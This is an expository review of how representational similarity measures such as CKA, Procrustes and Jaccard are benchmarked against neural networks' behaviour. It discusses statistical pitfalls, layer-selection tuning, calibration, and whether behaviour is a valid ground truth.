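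The recommendation for language is based on three architectures. Only one of them, SmolLM2, generates text, and *ReSi* tests it after fine-tuning for classification. All ten SmolLM2 models share the same pretrained weights. The results therefore provide little evidence about comparing large language models that differ in pretraining, or about detecting differences in the text they generate.

### When the models differ in more than their seed

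The prediction tests in *ReSi* never compare two architectures with each other. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared architectures in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, using 19 image models that included convolutional networks and Transformers, models trained with and without labels, and several networks with random weights. They applied eight similarity measures, mainly to the second-to-last layer, and compared the results with the models' behaviour on 20 datasets. Some datasets keep the ImageNet classes but change the pictures, for example to silhouettes. Others involve new tasks, such as recognising faces or flowers.

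Bo and colleagues measured behaviour by training a linear classifier on each model's activations and recording its predictions on new images. They then compared pairs of models in several ways, including whether both models confuse the same classes and get the same images right.

Procrustes and linear CKA agreed best with behaviour. Linear predictivity, which is common in neuroscience, agreed only moderately. It measures how well weighted sums of one network's neurons, fitted to each neuron of the other network, predict that neuron's activations on new inputs. On one dataset, whose images combine conflicting cues, Procrustes clearly separated trained from untrained networks, but linear predictivity did not.

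This result favours Procrustes and CKA, but it conflicts with *ReSi*, where Jaccard did best in vision. Bo and colleagues tested a close relative of Jaccard, the share of nearest neighbours that two representations have in common, and it was not among the best measures. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the different collections of models. An untrained network behaves very differently from a trained one, so a measure that separates the two groups will correlate with behaviour even if it can't order the trained networks. *ReSi*'s ten models per architecture are all trained, and the differences between them are much smaller.

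The linear classifier may also help CKA and Procrustes. Harvey and Lipshutz showed that both measures are closely related to what linear readouts can extract from a layer, and here a linear readout defines the behaviour. For image models, the result supports using CKA and Procrustes to find large differences in the information a layer makes available. It is weaker evidence for using them to find small differences between similar networks.

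Bo and colleagues also found that their behavioural measures agreed with each other more than their similarity measures did. The choice of behavioural measure may therefore matter less in a varied collection of models than it did for the ten BERTs on MNLI.

*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) uses known structure, rather than behaviour, as its ground truth. It scores measures on how well they recover both the differences in how image models were made and the organisation of the human visual cortex. The measures ranked in a consistent order across the models and the brain data, which suggests that a ranking can carry over when the question stays the same. No single measure captured everything, and a score that combined several did better than any of them. The combined score suits broad questions, such as which family a model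 belongs to, but a user still needs the separate measures to find out which property of the representations makes two models similar.

### Combining several layers

Khandait and Gerken's method, AD-CKA, merges several layers of each network before comparing the two networks, instead of combining several measures. Nearly all the measures in *ReSi* compare one layer with one other layer, but behaviour depends on the whole network.

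AD-CKA starts from the matrix of similarities between inputs that CKA uses. For each chosen layer, Khandait and Gerken centre this matrix, rescale it and add a constant, so that each row becomes a list of probabilities that add up to 1. Each entry is then the chance of stepping from one input to another, which is higher for inputs that the layer represents as similar. Multiplying the matrices of several layers gives the chance of moving from one input to another in one step per layer. AD-CKA applies CKA's formula to the products from the two networks.

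For two layers with centred tables C₁ and C₂, the product is

P₂P₁ = U + α₂α₁C₂C₁

where every entry of U is 1/n, n is the number of inputs, and α₁ and α₂ are the scaling factors. The other terms vanish because the rows and columns of a centred table add up to zero. CKA ignores both the constant and the scale, so AD-CKA in effect compares the products of the centred similarity tables. A pattern of similarity has to be present in all the chosen layers to survive the multiplication.

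On the accuracy test with BERT and SST-2, AD-CKA scored 0.43, the best result of any measure, while CKA scored −0.06. AD-CKA also did best on the challenge set of Ding and colleagues. The rho and tau headings in the table of challenge-set results appear to be swapped, since the values under tau for the three older measures match those that Ding and colleagues reported as rho. With the headings corrected, AD-CKA has a rho of 0.41 and a tau of 0.29 on Antonymy, and a rho of 0.20 and a tau of 0.14 on Numerical. The taus mean that it orders nearly 65% of pairs correctly on Antonymy, against 59% for Procrustes, and 57% on Numerical, against 54% for CKA.

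The challenge set result casts doubt on Ding and colleagues' explanation that CKA did worse on OOD accuracy because it depends on the largest principal components. AD-CKA multiplies tables, which should increase that dependence wherever the layers share their main directions, yet it did better than Procrustes. Either the explanation doesn't hold for this benchmark or the benefit of using several layers outweighs the effect.

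The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the older scores are averages of eight correlations, one per layer, while the AD-CKA score is a single correlation that uses all eight layers. Averaging the plain CKA distances over the layers before computing the correlation might also remove some noise and raise the score. Khandait and Gerken don't report this simpler alternative, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from their way of merging layers.

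### Tuning a measure on the benchmark

For *ReSi*, Khandait and Gerken used different layers for different tests. With BERT, they merged five layers spread through the network for the accuracy test and only the last two for the output test. With SmolLM2, they used three layers for the accuracy test and four neighbouring layers for the output test. The layers selected for the image classifiers also vary by architecture.

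Khandait and Gerken list the layers in an appendix but don't explain how or when they chose them. In the main text, they describe widely spread layers as "most effective" for accuracy and the deepest layers as best for outputs, which suggests that they compared several selections by their benchmark scores. If so, the reported scores are partly the result of choosing the layers that scored best. *ReSi* fixes the layer for the 24 older measures, so their layers couldn't be chosen this way.

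As a rough estimate, if the 45 pairs were independent, the rank correlation of a useless measure would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.15, and the best of ten independent attempts would average about 0.23. The layer selections overlap, which lowers this average, but the pairs share models, which probably raises it by making the scores more variable. Choosing the best layers is unlikely to produce a correlation of 0.43 by itself, but it could account for a good part of it.

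A direct check is to see whether the same layers work on other data. Khandait and Gerken used the same selections for SST-2 and MNLI, and their appendix gives both sets of scores. These are the results on the accuracy test:

| Model and dataset | CKA | AD-CKA |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | −0.06 | 0.43 |
| SmolLM2, SST-2 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| ALBERT, SST-2 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| BERT, MNLI | 0.18 | −0.09 |
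| SmolLM2, MNLI | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| ALBERT, MNLI | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.14 |

The paper's main table contains only the first two rows, where AD-CKA wins. AD-CKA loses on the other four, and plain CKA has twice its average score. CKA's average JSD correlation on the output test is also higher, at 0.34 compared with 0.18 for AD-CKA. On the accuracy test for the seven image classifiers, both average 0.01. The claim that merging layers is especially valuable for language models therefore holds for two models on one dataset, but the appendix contradicts it as a general rule.

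The results of the shortcut test with BERT and SST-2 also need checking. None of *ReSi*'s 24 measures scored above 0.64, but all seven that Khandait and Gerken computed themselves scored between 0.96 and 1.00. One of the seven is an ordinary version of CKA with a non-linear kernel. Another is a single-layer variant that stays close to plain CKA on most other tests but scored 1.00 here, against CKA's 0.38. Such a large increase across such different measures suggests a difference in the models or groups Khandait and Gerken used, more than an improvement in the measures.

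The challenge set provides better evidence for AD-CKA than *ReSi* does, because Khandait and Gerken used all eight layers there instead of selecting some. To get equally good evidence from *ReSi*, they could choose the layers on one dataset, keep the same layers for the others, and report only the scores on those others.

The recommendations by domain, such as Jaccard for image models, also need to be tested on architectures that weren't used to choose them. Klabunde and colleagues didn't tune any measure, but they picked the best of 24 in each domain using the same scores they reported, and a measure picked this way tends to do less well on new tests.

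## How certain are the scores?

Every score in the two suites comes from a limited set of trained models and would change if someone retrained them with new seeds. Klabunde and colleagues give a correlation one star if it is significant at the 5% level and two if it is significant at the 1% level. In their accuracy test, single stars start at about 0.29 and double stars at about 0.38. Those are the usual thresholds for 45 independent observations, but the 45 observations here are pairs drawn from only ten models, so they are not independent.

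### Ten models, 45 pairs

Each of the ten models belongs to nine pairs. If one model is unusual, all nine of its distances will be large. If its accuracy is also unusually low, its nine accuracy gaps will be large too, and a single coincidence will count nine times as evidence that larger distances go with larger accuracy gaps.

How much this matters depends on the collection. Some of the variation among the 45 accuracy gaps arises because certain models are far from all the others, and the rest is specific to particular pairs. Let a be the share that comes from whole models, and b the same share for the distances. If a measure has nothing to do with accuracy, its correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of

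√(ab/9 + (1 − a)(1 − b)/35)

With independent pairs, a and b are both about 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.15. Ten evenly spaced accuracies give a = 0.3, and if b is also 0.3, the standard deviation hardly changes. But if one outlier dominates both the gaps and the distances, so that a and b are 0.9, the standard deviation doubles to 0.30. A correlation of 0.4 is then only 1.3 standard deviations from zero, instead of 2.6. Ordinary p-values are slightly too small for a well-spread collection and far too small for one with an outlier.

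Ding and colleagues avoid part of the problem by measuring every distance from one reference model. The 100 fine-tuned BERTs in the HANS benchmark have different fine-tuning seeds, so each adds one fairly independent observation. The other language benchmarks reuse the same ten pretraining seeds, and Ding and colleagues call the p-values for those benchmarks invalid for this reason. They add that correct p-values would tend to be larger, so the non-significant results on the Numerical test would stay non-significant.

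The same reasoning weakens the results that did look significant. On the Antonymy test, Procrustes passed the 5% threshold at seven of the eight layers. Suppose that 70% of the variance in both distance and accuracy lay between the ten pretraining groups. The standard correction for clustered samples divides the number of models by 1 + 9 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 5.4, which leaves the equivalent of 18 or 19 independent models. A correlation would then have to exceed about 0.39 instead of 0.17, and no layer reaches that under any of the three measures. (The appendix also prints p-values of 1.0 beside mean-CCA correlations as high as 0.86, apparently because the calculation tested for the opposite sign.)

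### Resampling whole models

For the HANS benchmark, Ding and colleagues estimated uncertainty with a bootstrap, which treats the available models as representative of all the models the same recipe could produce. In each of 2,000 draws, they sampled 100 models with replacement from the original 100, so some appeared several times and others not at all. They used the most accurate model in the draw as the reference, recomputed each measure's correlation and recorded the differences between these correlations. They called a difference significant if the middle 95% of its values excluded zero.

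In layers 8 to 12, PWCCA scored significantly higher than Procrustes, and Procrustes significantly higher than CKA. The main text ranks them in the same order, but the differences in earlier layers were only sometimes significant, so the ranking holds mainly for the deeper half of the network.

Estimating the difference between two scores directly is much more precise than comparing their separate error bars. At layer 8, Procrustes scored 0.643 and PWCCA 0.653. An ordinary 95% interval for the Procrustes score would run from about 0.51 to 0.75, which includes the PWCCA score. The gap of 0.01 can still be significant because a lucky draw of models raises both scores together, so the gap varies less than either score.

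A bootstrap only accounts for variation in what it resamples. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) describes the options for a similar problem, correlating automatic scores for text summaries with human ratings. Resampling the summarisation systems supports conclusions about new systems on the same inputs. Resampling the inputs instead supports conclusions about new inputs, but only for the same systems. Ding and colleagues resampled only models, so their intervals don't account for the choice of sentences.

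Resampling both models and inputs needs a correction. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, studied the equivalent problem in neuroscience, where the two factors are people and the stimuli shown to them. They found that a simple bootstrap over both factors counts the measurement noise three times. Their correction combines the variances from three bootstraps:

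corrected variance = 2 × (variance from people + variance from stimuli) − variance from both

If people contribute 4, stimuli 1 and noise 1, the true total is 6. The single bootstraps give 5 for people and 2 for stimuli, because each includes the noise, and the double bootstrap gives 8. The corrected total is 2 × (5 + 2) − 8 = 6.

Schütt and colleagues also work with tables of pairwise distances, so their method suits the all-pairs design of *ReSi*. They resample whole stimuli and leave out any comparison of a stimulus with itself. In their simulations, this gave a good estimate of how much results vary with new stimuli. If ten models were resampled this way, an average draw would contain only six or seven different models and about 18 of the original 45 pairs, so the intervals would be rough.

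### Relabelling models and adding seeds

The Mantel test checks whether a correlation could have arisen by chance. The tester keeps the accuracy gaps fixed, randomly shuffles the models' labels in the table of distances, and recomputes the correlation many times. Each model's nine distances move together, so the dependence between pairs remains. Shuffling the 45 distances individually would break up these groups and treat the distances as independent. The p-value is the share of relabellings that give a correlation at least as high as the real one.

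Ten models can be relabelled in about 3.6 million ways, but three can be relabelled in only six, so the p-value for three models can't fall below 1/6. A tester with three seeds per size, as in Delphi, can't get a significant result from any one size.

The test also assumes that the models are interchangeable. Gröger and colleagues point out that grouped samples need shuffles that preserve the groups. For the BERT medium models, it would be simpler to compute a separate correlation within each of the ten pretraining groups and treat the results as ten observations. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* does this with people, using a signed-rank test on one correlation per person. Each correlation would be noisy, but if all ten were positive, the one-sided p-value would be 1/1024.

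Training more models helps more than any of these corrections. The table shows the standard deviation of the correlation a useless measure would get, both if all pairs are treated as independent and in the worst case, where the pairs carry no more information than the models themselves.

| Models | Pairs | Independent pairs | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 25 | 300 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
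| 100 | 4,950 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

A tester could already get the second row from the public MultiBERTs, but researchers still compare new measures on the small sets. Khandait and Gerken, for example, scored theirs on the same 45 pairs per setting and printed the best value in bold.

### Twenty-four measures at once

The main results table in *ReSi* covers 24 measures in three domains, so the accuracy test alone produces 72 correlations. If no measure tracked accuracy, about 3.6 of these correlations would pass the 5% threshold by chance. Seventeen passed, but six of those had the wrong sign, meaning that models with larger accuracy gaps looked more alike.

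Seventeen is well above 3.6, but the 72 results are not independent either. All 24 measures in a domain use the same ten models, and many of the measures are closely related. The six results with the wrong sign all come from BERT, so one unlucky set of ten BERT models could have produced all of them. Three of the six belong to PWCCA, GULP and the eigenspace overlap score, which are all closely related to CCA.

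The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 72 tests and 45 supposedly independent pairs, a correlation would have to reach about 0.49 to pass. The highest in the accuracy test is 0.42, so none would pass.

The Bonferroni correction is too strict when the measures overlap this much. An alternative is to adapt the Mantel test by randomly relabeling the models, computing all 24 correlations, keeping the highest, and repeating. A real score is significant if it exceeds 95% of those maxima. *Invariant recognition drives neural representations of action sequences* used a stricter version when comparing several models with brain recordings. It reshuffled the rows and columns of the brain data's distance table 100 times per model and took the highest score from any model in any round as the chance level.

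The same caution applies to choosing the best similarity measure. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues note that Jaccard similarity has the best average rank in *ReSi*'s JSD test, but that its rank in individual settings varies from 1 to 18. Some of that variation probably reflects real differences between architectures, but ten models per setting are too few to determine how much.

### When depth does the work

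A high correlation can be statistically reliable and still be weak evidence of a measure's quality. In the layer-depth benchmark, depth affects both the distance between representations and probe accuracy, so a tool that only counted layers could do well. If the number of layers between two representations accounted for 80% of the variance in the accuracy gaps, that tool's correlation would be √0.8, or about 0.89. The three real measures scored between 0.76 and 0.88 on the QNLI probe.

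This trivial tool does well on *ReSi*'s layer monotonicity test by design, because the test's target is that same number. PWCCA got a perfect score on the test with BERT, even though it correlated negatively with accuracy gaps. The deletion benchmark has a similar shortcut, because a tool could count the remaining principal components.

Neither suite includes such baselines, and both should. A measure that can't beat layer counting on a benchmark has not shown that it detects anything else. A partial correlation, which estimates what remains of a relationship once a third variable is held constant, can show how much a measure adds. Suppose a measure's distances correlate at 0.88 with the accuracy gaps and at 0.95 with the number of layers, and the gaps correlate at 0.90 with the number of layers. Then

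(0.88 − 0.95 × 0.90) / √((1 − 0.95²)(1 − 0.90²)) ≈ 0.18

Almost all of the impressive 0.88 would come from depth.

Comparing networks only at the same layer, as the HANS benchmark and the challenge set already do, is cleaner. But probe accuracy depends only weakly on the seed, so there is much less variation to detect within one layer.

### Models that barely differ

Correlations shrink when the models in a collection behave almost alike, even if the measure works as well as before. If the standard deviation of the behaviour falls to a fraction u of its former value and everything else stays the same, a correlation r becomes

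ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Procrustes scored 0.55 on HANS. If the accuracies were only a third as spread out, the formula would give 0.21, close to the 0.24 that Procrustes scored on Antonymy. A narrower range could explain much of the difference between the two scores, so testers should report the spread of the behaviour next to every score.

Some of the measured spread is also luck. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with the same full-length recipe and different seeds. Their test accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the best and worst were 1.4 points apart. When Jordan split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images, the top quarter of networks on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so the networks were almost equally good even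 though they made different mistakes.

To estimate how much they really differed, Jordan subtracted the variance that would arise if each network's errors on different images were independent:

true variance = n/(n − 1) × (measured variance − (1/n²) Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ))

Here n is the number of test examples and eᵢ is the share of networks that get example i wrong. The resulting standard deviation was 0.033 points.

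The highest correlation with measured accuracy that we can expect from a tool, even one that ranks the models perfectly by true accuracy, is the true standard deviation divided by the measured one. The table shows this limit for Jordan's estimates, which include 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of BERT base and BERT large on MRPC, which tests whether a model can tell if two sentences are paraphrases. The last column assumes that accuracies are normally distributed.

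| Models | Measured SD (points) | True SD (points) | Cap with the best model as reference | Cap over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifiers | 0.149 | 0.033 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| BERT base | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| BERT large | 2.24 | 2.08 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

The cap over all pairs is lower because the accuracy gap is an absolute difference, which ignores which model scored higher. Noise can reverse the order of two similar models, and the size of the measured gap is then only weakly related to the size of the true gap. The caps with a single reference are optimistic because they assume that the reference is the best model. In Jordan's experiment, the network that did best on one half of the test set was no better than average on the other half.

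These numbers help explain why *ReSi*'s accuracy test found so little on ImageNet-100, where the models of each type also differ only in seed. The one exception to the cap is when the tester computes the representations from the same examples used to measure accuracy. A tool could then detect which of those examples a model gets wrong, and so track the luck as well.

Jordan's formula needs many runs to estimate each example's error rate. With fewer models, a tester can split the test set in half and correlate the models' accuracies on the two halves. If that correlation is r, the cap is √(2r/(1 + r)), which is 0.82 when r is 0.5. *Temporal dynamics of visual representations in the infant brain* uses this formula for its noise ceiling, but splits participants instead of test examples. With only ten models, r is very uncertain.

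The best way to raise the cap is to choose a behaviour on which the models really differ. Jordan trained 1,000 ImageNet classifiers and estimated a true standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary test images, but 0.257 on sketches of the same classes. This supports Ding and colleagues' use of OOD accuracy. Fine-tuned language models can differ more than image classifiers. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and found results varied about twice as much as sampling error on its 1,000-item test would produce. If the measured spread is twice the noise it contains, the cap is √(1 − ¼), or about 0.87.

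Noise in the measured accuracies does not explain every low score. Procrustes, for example, had a negative correlation on images with altered contrast, where the image classifiers in the challenge set differed widely in accuracy. With 10,000 test images and independent errors, sampling noise would add a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point to each accuracy, so the cap on the correlation is close to 1.

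### Calibrating similarity against chance

Relabelling models tests whether a benchmark score exceeds chance. Gröger and colleagues instead shuffle the inputs, to test whether two representations are more alike than unrelated ones would be. They set a threshold t at roughly the 95th percentile of 200 scores computed on shuffled inputs. They then rescale a score s to (s − t)/(1 − t), or set it to zero if s is below t.

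Across 204 pairs of image and language models, this calibration lowered linear CKA's correlation with the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and Procrustes's from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85.

*From Plato to Aristotle*, an October 2026 reply by Shi, Han and colleagues, disputes the result for CKA by showing that calibrating the maximum over layers can itself create a misleading trend. CKA's chance level is higher for layers whose activations vary in many directions. The layers with the highest chance level therefore set the threshold, even if the best real match is elsewhere. For example, if the best match rises from 0.30 in a small model to 0.35 in a large one while the threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.20, the calibrated score falls from 0.22 to 0.19.

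Shi and colleagues measured how strongly CKA correlated with language-model size in four model families, before and after this calibration:

| Family | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families when the layer was fixed in advance, at the middle or the end of the network. The LLaMA-1 trend still reversed when each pair of layers was calibrated before taking the maximum. These results are fragile too. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, so no p-value for their trends can be below 1/6, and a different way of normalising the activations changed the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer from 0.70 to −1.00. It therefore remains unclear whether large networks converge in their overall geometry.

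When a suite's models share an architecture, the chance level is usually similar for every pair, so calibration should hardly change the order of the distances or the rank correlation. Calibration matters more when a suite mixes widths or depths. The safest choice then is to fix the layers beforehand and use a debiased version of CKA, whose chance level is zero for every pair of layers. In all four families, calibration changed the trend of debiased CKA by 0.06 or less.

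Neighbour overlap has a different problem, because it depends on how many inputs the tester uses. For pairs of image and language models, Shi and colleagues found that the median overlap among ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.091 with 256 inputs to 0.0085 with 16,384. The drop remains after subtracting the overlap expected by chance, which is about 0.04 and 0.0006 respectively. With more inputs, the ten nearest neighbours are closer together, so the comparison is finer. The scores stayed almost the same when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of inputs, at least when it started at ten or more. A tester who compares Jaccard scores across datasets of different sizes should therefore scale the number of neighbours with the number of inputs.

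## Is behaviour the right ground truth for internal similarity?

Statistics can show how closely a measure follows behaviour, but not whether it should. Two networks may give the same answers but compute them differently, and a benchmark based on behaviour then penalises a measure that correctly detects the difference. Two representations can also get a high similarity score even though the networks behave differently.

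### Same outputs, different representations

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied networks simple enough to analyse completely. These have two layers of weights and no non-linear steps, so an input x produces the hidden representation h = W₁x and then the output W₂h. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any invertible matrix Q, and replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The two changes cancel, so every output stays the same, but the hidden representation is now Qh.
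2. If Q is a rotation, the dot products between inputs stay the same too. If Q stretches some directions more than others, they change.
3. The first layer can also pass on features of the input that the task doesn't need, as long as the second layer ignores them or cancels them out.
4. The solutions with the lowest possible error therefore form a large family, whose members can have almost any hidden representation.
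5. Extra demands shrink the family. The solutions with the smallest total weights, ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², all have the same table of dot products, which depends only on the training data. The solutions with the smallest hidden activations and output weights also share a table, but usually a different one.

Braun and colleagues call a representation task-specific if the training data determine its table of dot products, and task-agnostic if the table depends on which solution the network happens to have. They found that resistance to noise in the weights pushes a network towards a task-specific representation, while low error on new data and resistance to noise in the inputs do not.

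In simulations, networks drifted at random among equally good solutions. RSA scores involving task-agnostic networks rose and fell unpredictably, even when both networks computed the same function. How well one network's hidden neurons predicted another's depended mainly on the networks' types of solution, and only slightly on whether the two computed the same function.

Non-linear networks can also differ in their hidden activations while predicting the same labels. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then altered it until its hidden activations for 1,024 images, displayed as a picture, looked like two elephants. The altered network predicted the same labels as the original on the whole training set.

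Detecting an internal difference that leaves outputs unchanged doesn't always deserve credit. For example, adding neurons with no outgoing weights changes a network's representation but none of its outputs. Few people would say that the enlarged network computes its answers differently, so it seems fair to penalise a measure that reacts strongly to the added neurons. Yet when Braun and colleagues added noise to the weights, the enlarged networks lost accuracy faster than the originals. A tester who cares about this difference can count it as functional by measuring accuracy after a disturbance.

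The freedom is also probably smaller in practice than in principle. Common training methods tend to favour solutions with small weights, which in the linear case have a fixed geometry. Models that differ only in seed may therefore differ less internally than the theory allows. Mixing training recipes is riskier, because two task-specific networks of different types can have different tables even when they compute the same function.

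Behaviour can also fail to identify the representation that produced it. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) fitted a linear map on top of each of 20 vision models to predict which of three pictures people would choose as the odd one out. They then generated artificial answers from one model at a time, as noisy as human answers, and refitted all 20 models to them. Even with millions of answers, the model that generated them predicted them best in fewer than 80% of the simulations, where guessing would be right 5% of the time. Much of the confusion came from the linear map, which changed the models' geometry to fit the answers, so the result is evidence against flexible fitting more than against behavioural data in general.

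### A one-way implication

Almudévar and Ortega (2026) argue in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. Their definitions use conditional mutual information. If X is the input, Y the answer to a task, and Z₁ and Z₂ two representations of X, then I(Y; Z₂ | Z₁), for example, is the information about Y that Z₂ adds once Z₁ is known.

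- Functional similarity for task Y: I(Y; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(Y; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0
- Representational similarity: I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0

If neither of two representations has information about the input that the other lacks, neither has extra information about an answer that depends only on the input. The converse is false because two representations can both preserve an object's class while only one preserves the background.

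These definitions assume that any information present in a representation can be extracted, however complex its encoding, so Almudévar and Ortega also give versions for a restricted set of readouts, such as all linear maps. Usable information is the reduction in prediction error that the best readout in the set can achieve. Similarity then depends on the set, and a larger set can raise it but not lower it. For example, two representations may look different if only rotations are allowed, but identical if any linear map is allowed.

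The restricted proof needs two assumptions. The same input must always produce the same activations, which is true of most networks after training. The set of permitted maps must also be closed under composition, meaning that applying one permitted map after another is itself a permitted map. Linear maps meet this condition, since a linear map from Z₁ to Z₂ followed by a linear readout of Z₂ is a linear readout of Z₁. Networks with exactly one hidden layer of a fixed width don't, because chaining two of them gives a network with two hidden layers.

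For their experiment, Almudévar and Ortega trained or downloaded 58 image classifiers with 14 architectures and compared 12,459 pairs of layers. They scored representational similarity by how well a permitted map could reconstruct one layer's activations from the other's:

1 − (smallest mean squared error) / (variance of the target activations)

They scored functional similarity by stitching, which feeds one network's activations through a small trained layer into the later layers of another. The score is the stitched network's accuracy divided by the second network's original accuracy. For both scores, they used the lower of the values from the two directions, since stitching often worked well in one direction and badly in the other.

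As representational similarity approached 1, the share of pairs with an accuracy ratio above 0.95 also approached 1. This held whether the permitted maps were rotations, rotations with rescaling, or any linear map plus a constant. As the theory predicts, many pairs with low representational similarity also had ratios above 0.95.

The theorem's guarantee holds only when reconstruction is perfect. If two representations are identical except that one lacks a component holding 1% of the variance, the reconstruction score is still 0.99, however much the network depends on that component. CKA missed losses of this kind in the deletion trial with BERT. The experiment on image classifiers suggests such cases are uncommon among trained classifiers of the same broad type, but it included no Transformers or language models.

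Functional similarity in this sense concerns what a readout could extract from a network, which is also not quite the same as behaviour, because two networks can hold the same information but use it differently. For instance, two of the fine-tuned BERTs might both encode word order while only one classifier relies on it. The theorem therefore applies more directly to benchmarks based on probe accuracy than to those based on OOD accuracy.

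### When scores and behaviour separate

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed how much CKA can change while accuracy stays almost the same. They took an image classifier that scored 85.9% on CIFAR-10 and trained it further to keep its outputs close to the original ones while making the CKA scores between its layers match a chosen pattern.

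| Target for the CKA scores | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| First and last layers similar | 85.4% |
| All layers similar | 85.5% |
| All layers dissimilar | 85.4% |
| Pictures, including a Christmas tree and a carrot | 85.3% to 85.7% |

Accuracy alone doesn't prove that behaviour stayed the same. With error rates of 14.1% and 14.6%, the two networks could disagree on between 0.5% and 28.7% of images. The training goal probably kept disagreement towards the lower end of that range, but a measured disagreement rate would have been better evidence.

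When Davari and colleagues examined the network whose layers had all become similar, they found that a group of images from a single class had moved far away from the rest in the last hidden layer. Their main theorem describes the effect of such a move. Take a centred representation, leave a share r of the inputs in place (at most half), and push the others further and further in one direction. The CKA score between the original and the altered version approaches

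r/(1 − r) × ‖m‖²/V × √D

Here m is the average activation vector of the inputs left in place, V is the average squared length of all the activation vectors, and D is the effective number of dimensions. The formula also covers a single outlier, because after centring it makes no difference whether one point moves or all the others do. With 10,000 inputs, an outlier of typical original length and 25 effective dimensions, the limit is 5/9,999, or about 0.0005, so two representations that agree on 9,999 of the inputs can look almost completely unrelated.

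Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures and mention Procrustes as easy to interpret. But Procrustes has the same weakness when the tables are scaled to size 1, because the outlier then accounts for nearly all of one table's size. In the same example, the squared distance approaches 1.98 out of a possible 2. Jaccard similarity would hardly change, since moving one point changes few lists of nearest neighbours.

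Noise can have a similar effect. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers two representations that are identical except that one also has many neurons carrying strong random noise. CKA then falls to at most about √(k/n), where k is the number of dimensions in the shared part and n is the number of inputs. For 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, this limit is about 0.1.

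CKA can also be high when networks do different things. Davari and colleagues compared a normally trained classifier with one that had memorised random labels and with an untrained one. The early layers had fairly high CKA scores in both comparisons, although their filters looked very different and their features were not equally useful when tested with probes. This objection to CKA is weaker than it seems, because early layers may preserve much the same information about a picture whatever the network does with it later. But similarity between one pair of layers is not enough to infer that the networks as a whole are alike.

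Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams showed that CKA reflects the agreement between the best readouts, averaged over tasks whose target values are uncorrelated across inputs. In such tasks, two nearly identical photographs are no more likely to have similar targets than two unrelated ones, which is true of few real tasks. A tester who knows which task matters can use the same formula without the averaging to compute the agreement for that task alone.

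Procrustes is stricter, since a small distance guarantees that the readouts differ little on average. Whether a small average difference between readouts implies a small Procrustes distance depends on how many dimensions the difference between the representations is spread across. For tables scaled to size 1, suppose the average squared difference between readouts is 0.02. If the difference between the representations occupies about two dimensions, the squared Procrustes distance must lie between 0.01 and 0.2. If that difference is spread across 50 dimensions, the squared distance must lie between 0.27 and 1. A large Procrustes distance can therefore be the sum of many small differences, each of which a single behavioural test could easily miss.

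None of this shows that misleading scores are common. Davari and colleagues say that the changes they describe may never arise in many applications. But they also cite work in which a few dominant images caused high CKA scores between the later layers of large networks, even though no one was trying to manipulate the scores. They advise particular caution with models whose training procedure is unknown, as is the case for many downloaded models.

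### Which errors count against a measure

According to the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, models that behave differently must have different representations at some layer, unless the final classifier explains the whole difference, but models that behave alike may also have different representations. This is hard to reconcile with *ReSi*, where Klabunde and colleagues describe the ideal measure as one that correlates perfectly with output similarity. If models with the same outputs can differ internally, even a faultless measure of representational similarity would not achieve that correlation. Ding and colleagues were more careful and expected correlations well below 1.

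A benchmark should not count the two kinds of mismatch between internal distance and behaviour equally. A small distance between models that behave very differently is a clear failure, at least if it occurs at every layer. A large distance between models that behave alike could be a false alarm or a real finding, and behaviour can't show which. A rank correlation doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of mismatch.

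Almudévar and Ortega plot functional similarity at each level of representational similarity, which is closer to the right test. A suite could similarly take the 10% of model pairs that a measure places closest together and report the largest functional gaps among them. For a good measure, none of these gaps should be large, however it ranks the other pairs. This works only if some models in the collection really are close.

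Defenders of behavioural benchmarks can also reply, as Ding and colleagues do, by using many functionalities, so that a difference missed by one test appears in another. This helps with models like the 100 BERTs, but not with differences that never affect an output. Finer functionalities help too. Almudévar and Ortega proved that functional similarity on a detailed task implies similarity on any coarser version of it. In their tests on CIFAR-100, pairs of layers nearly always scored at least as high on 20 broad classes as on the original 100. A suite that compares detailed predictions therefore leaves fewer internal differences unexplained than one that compares broad categories.

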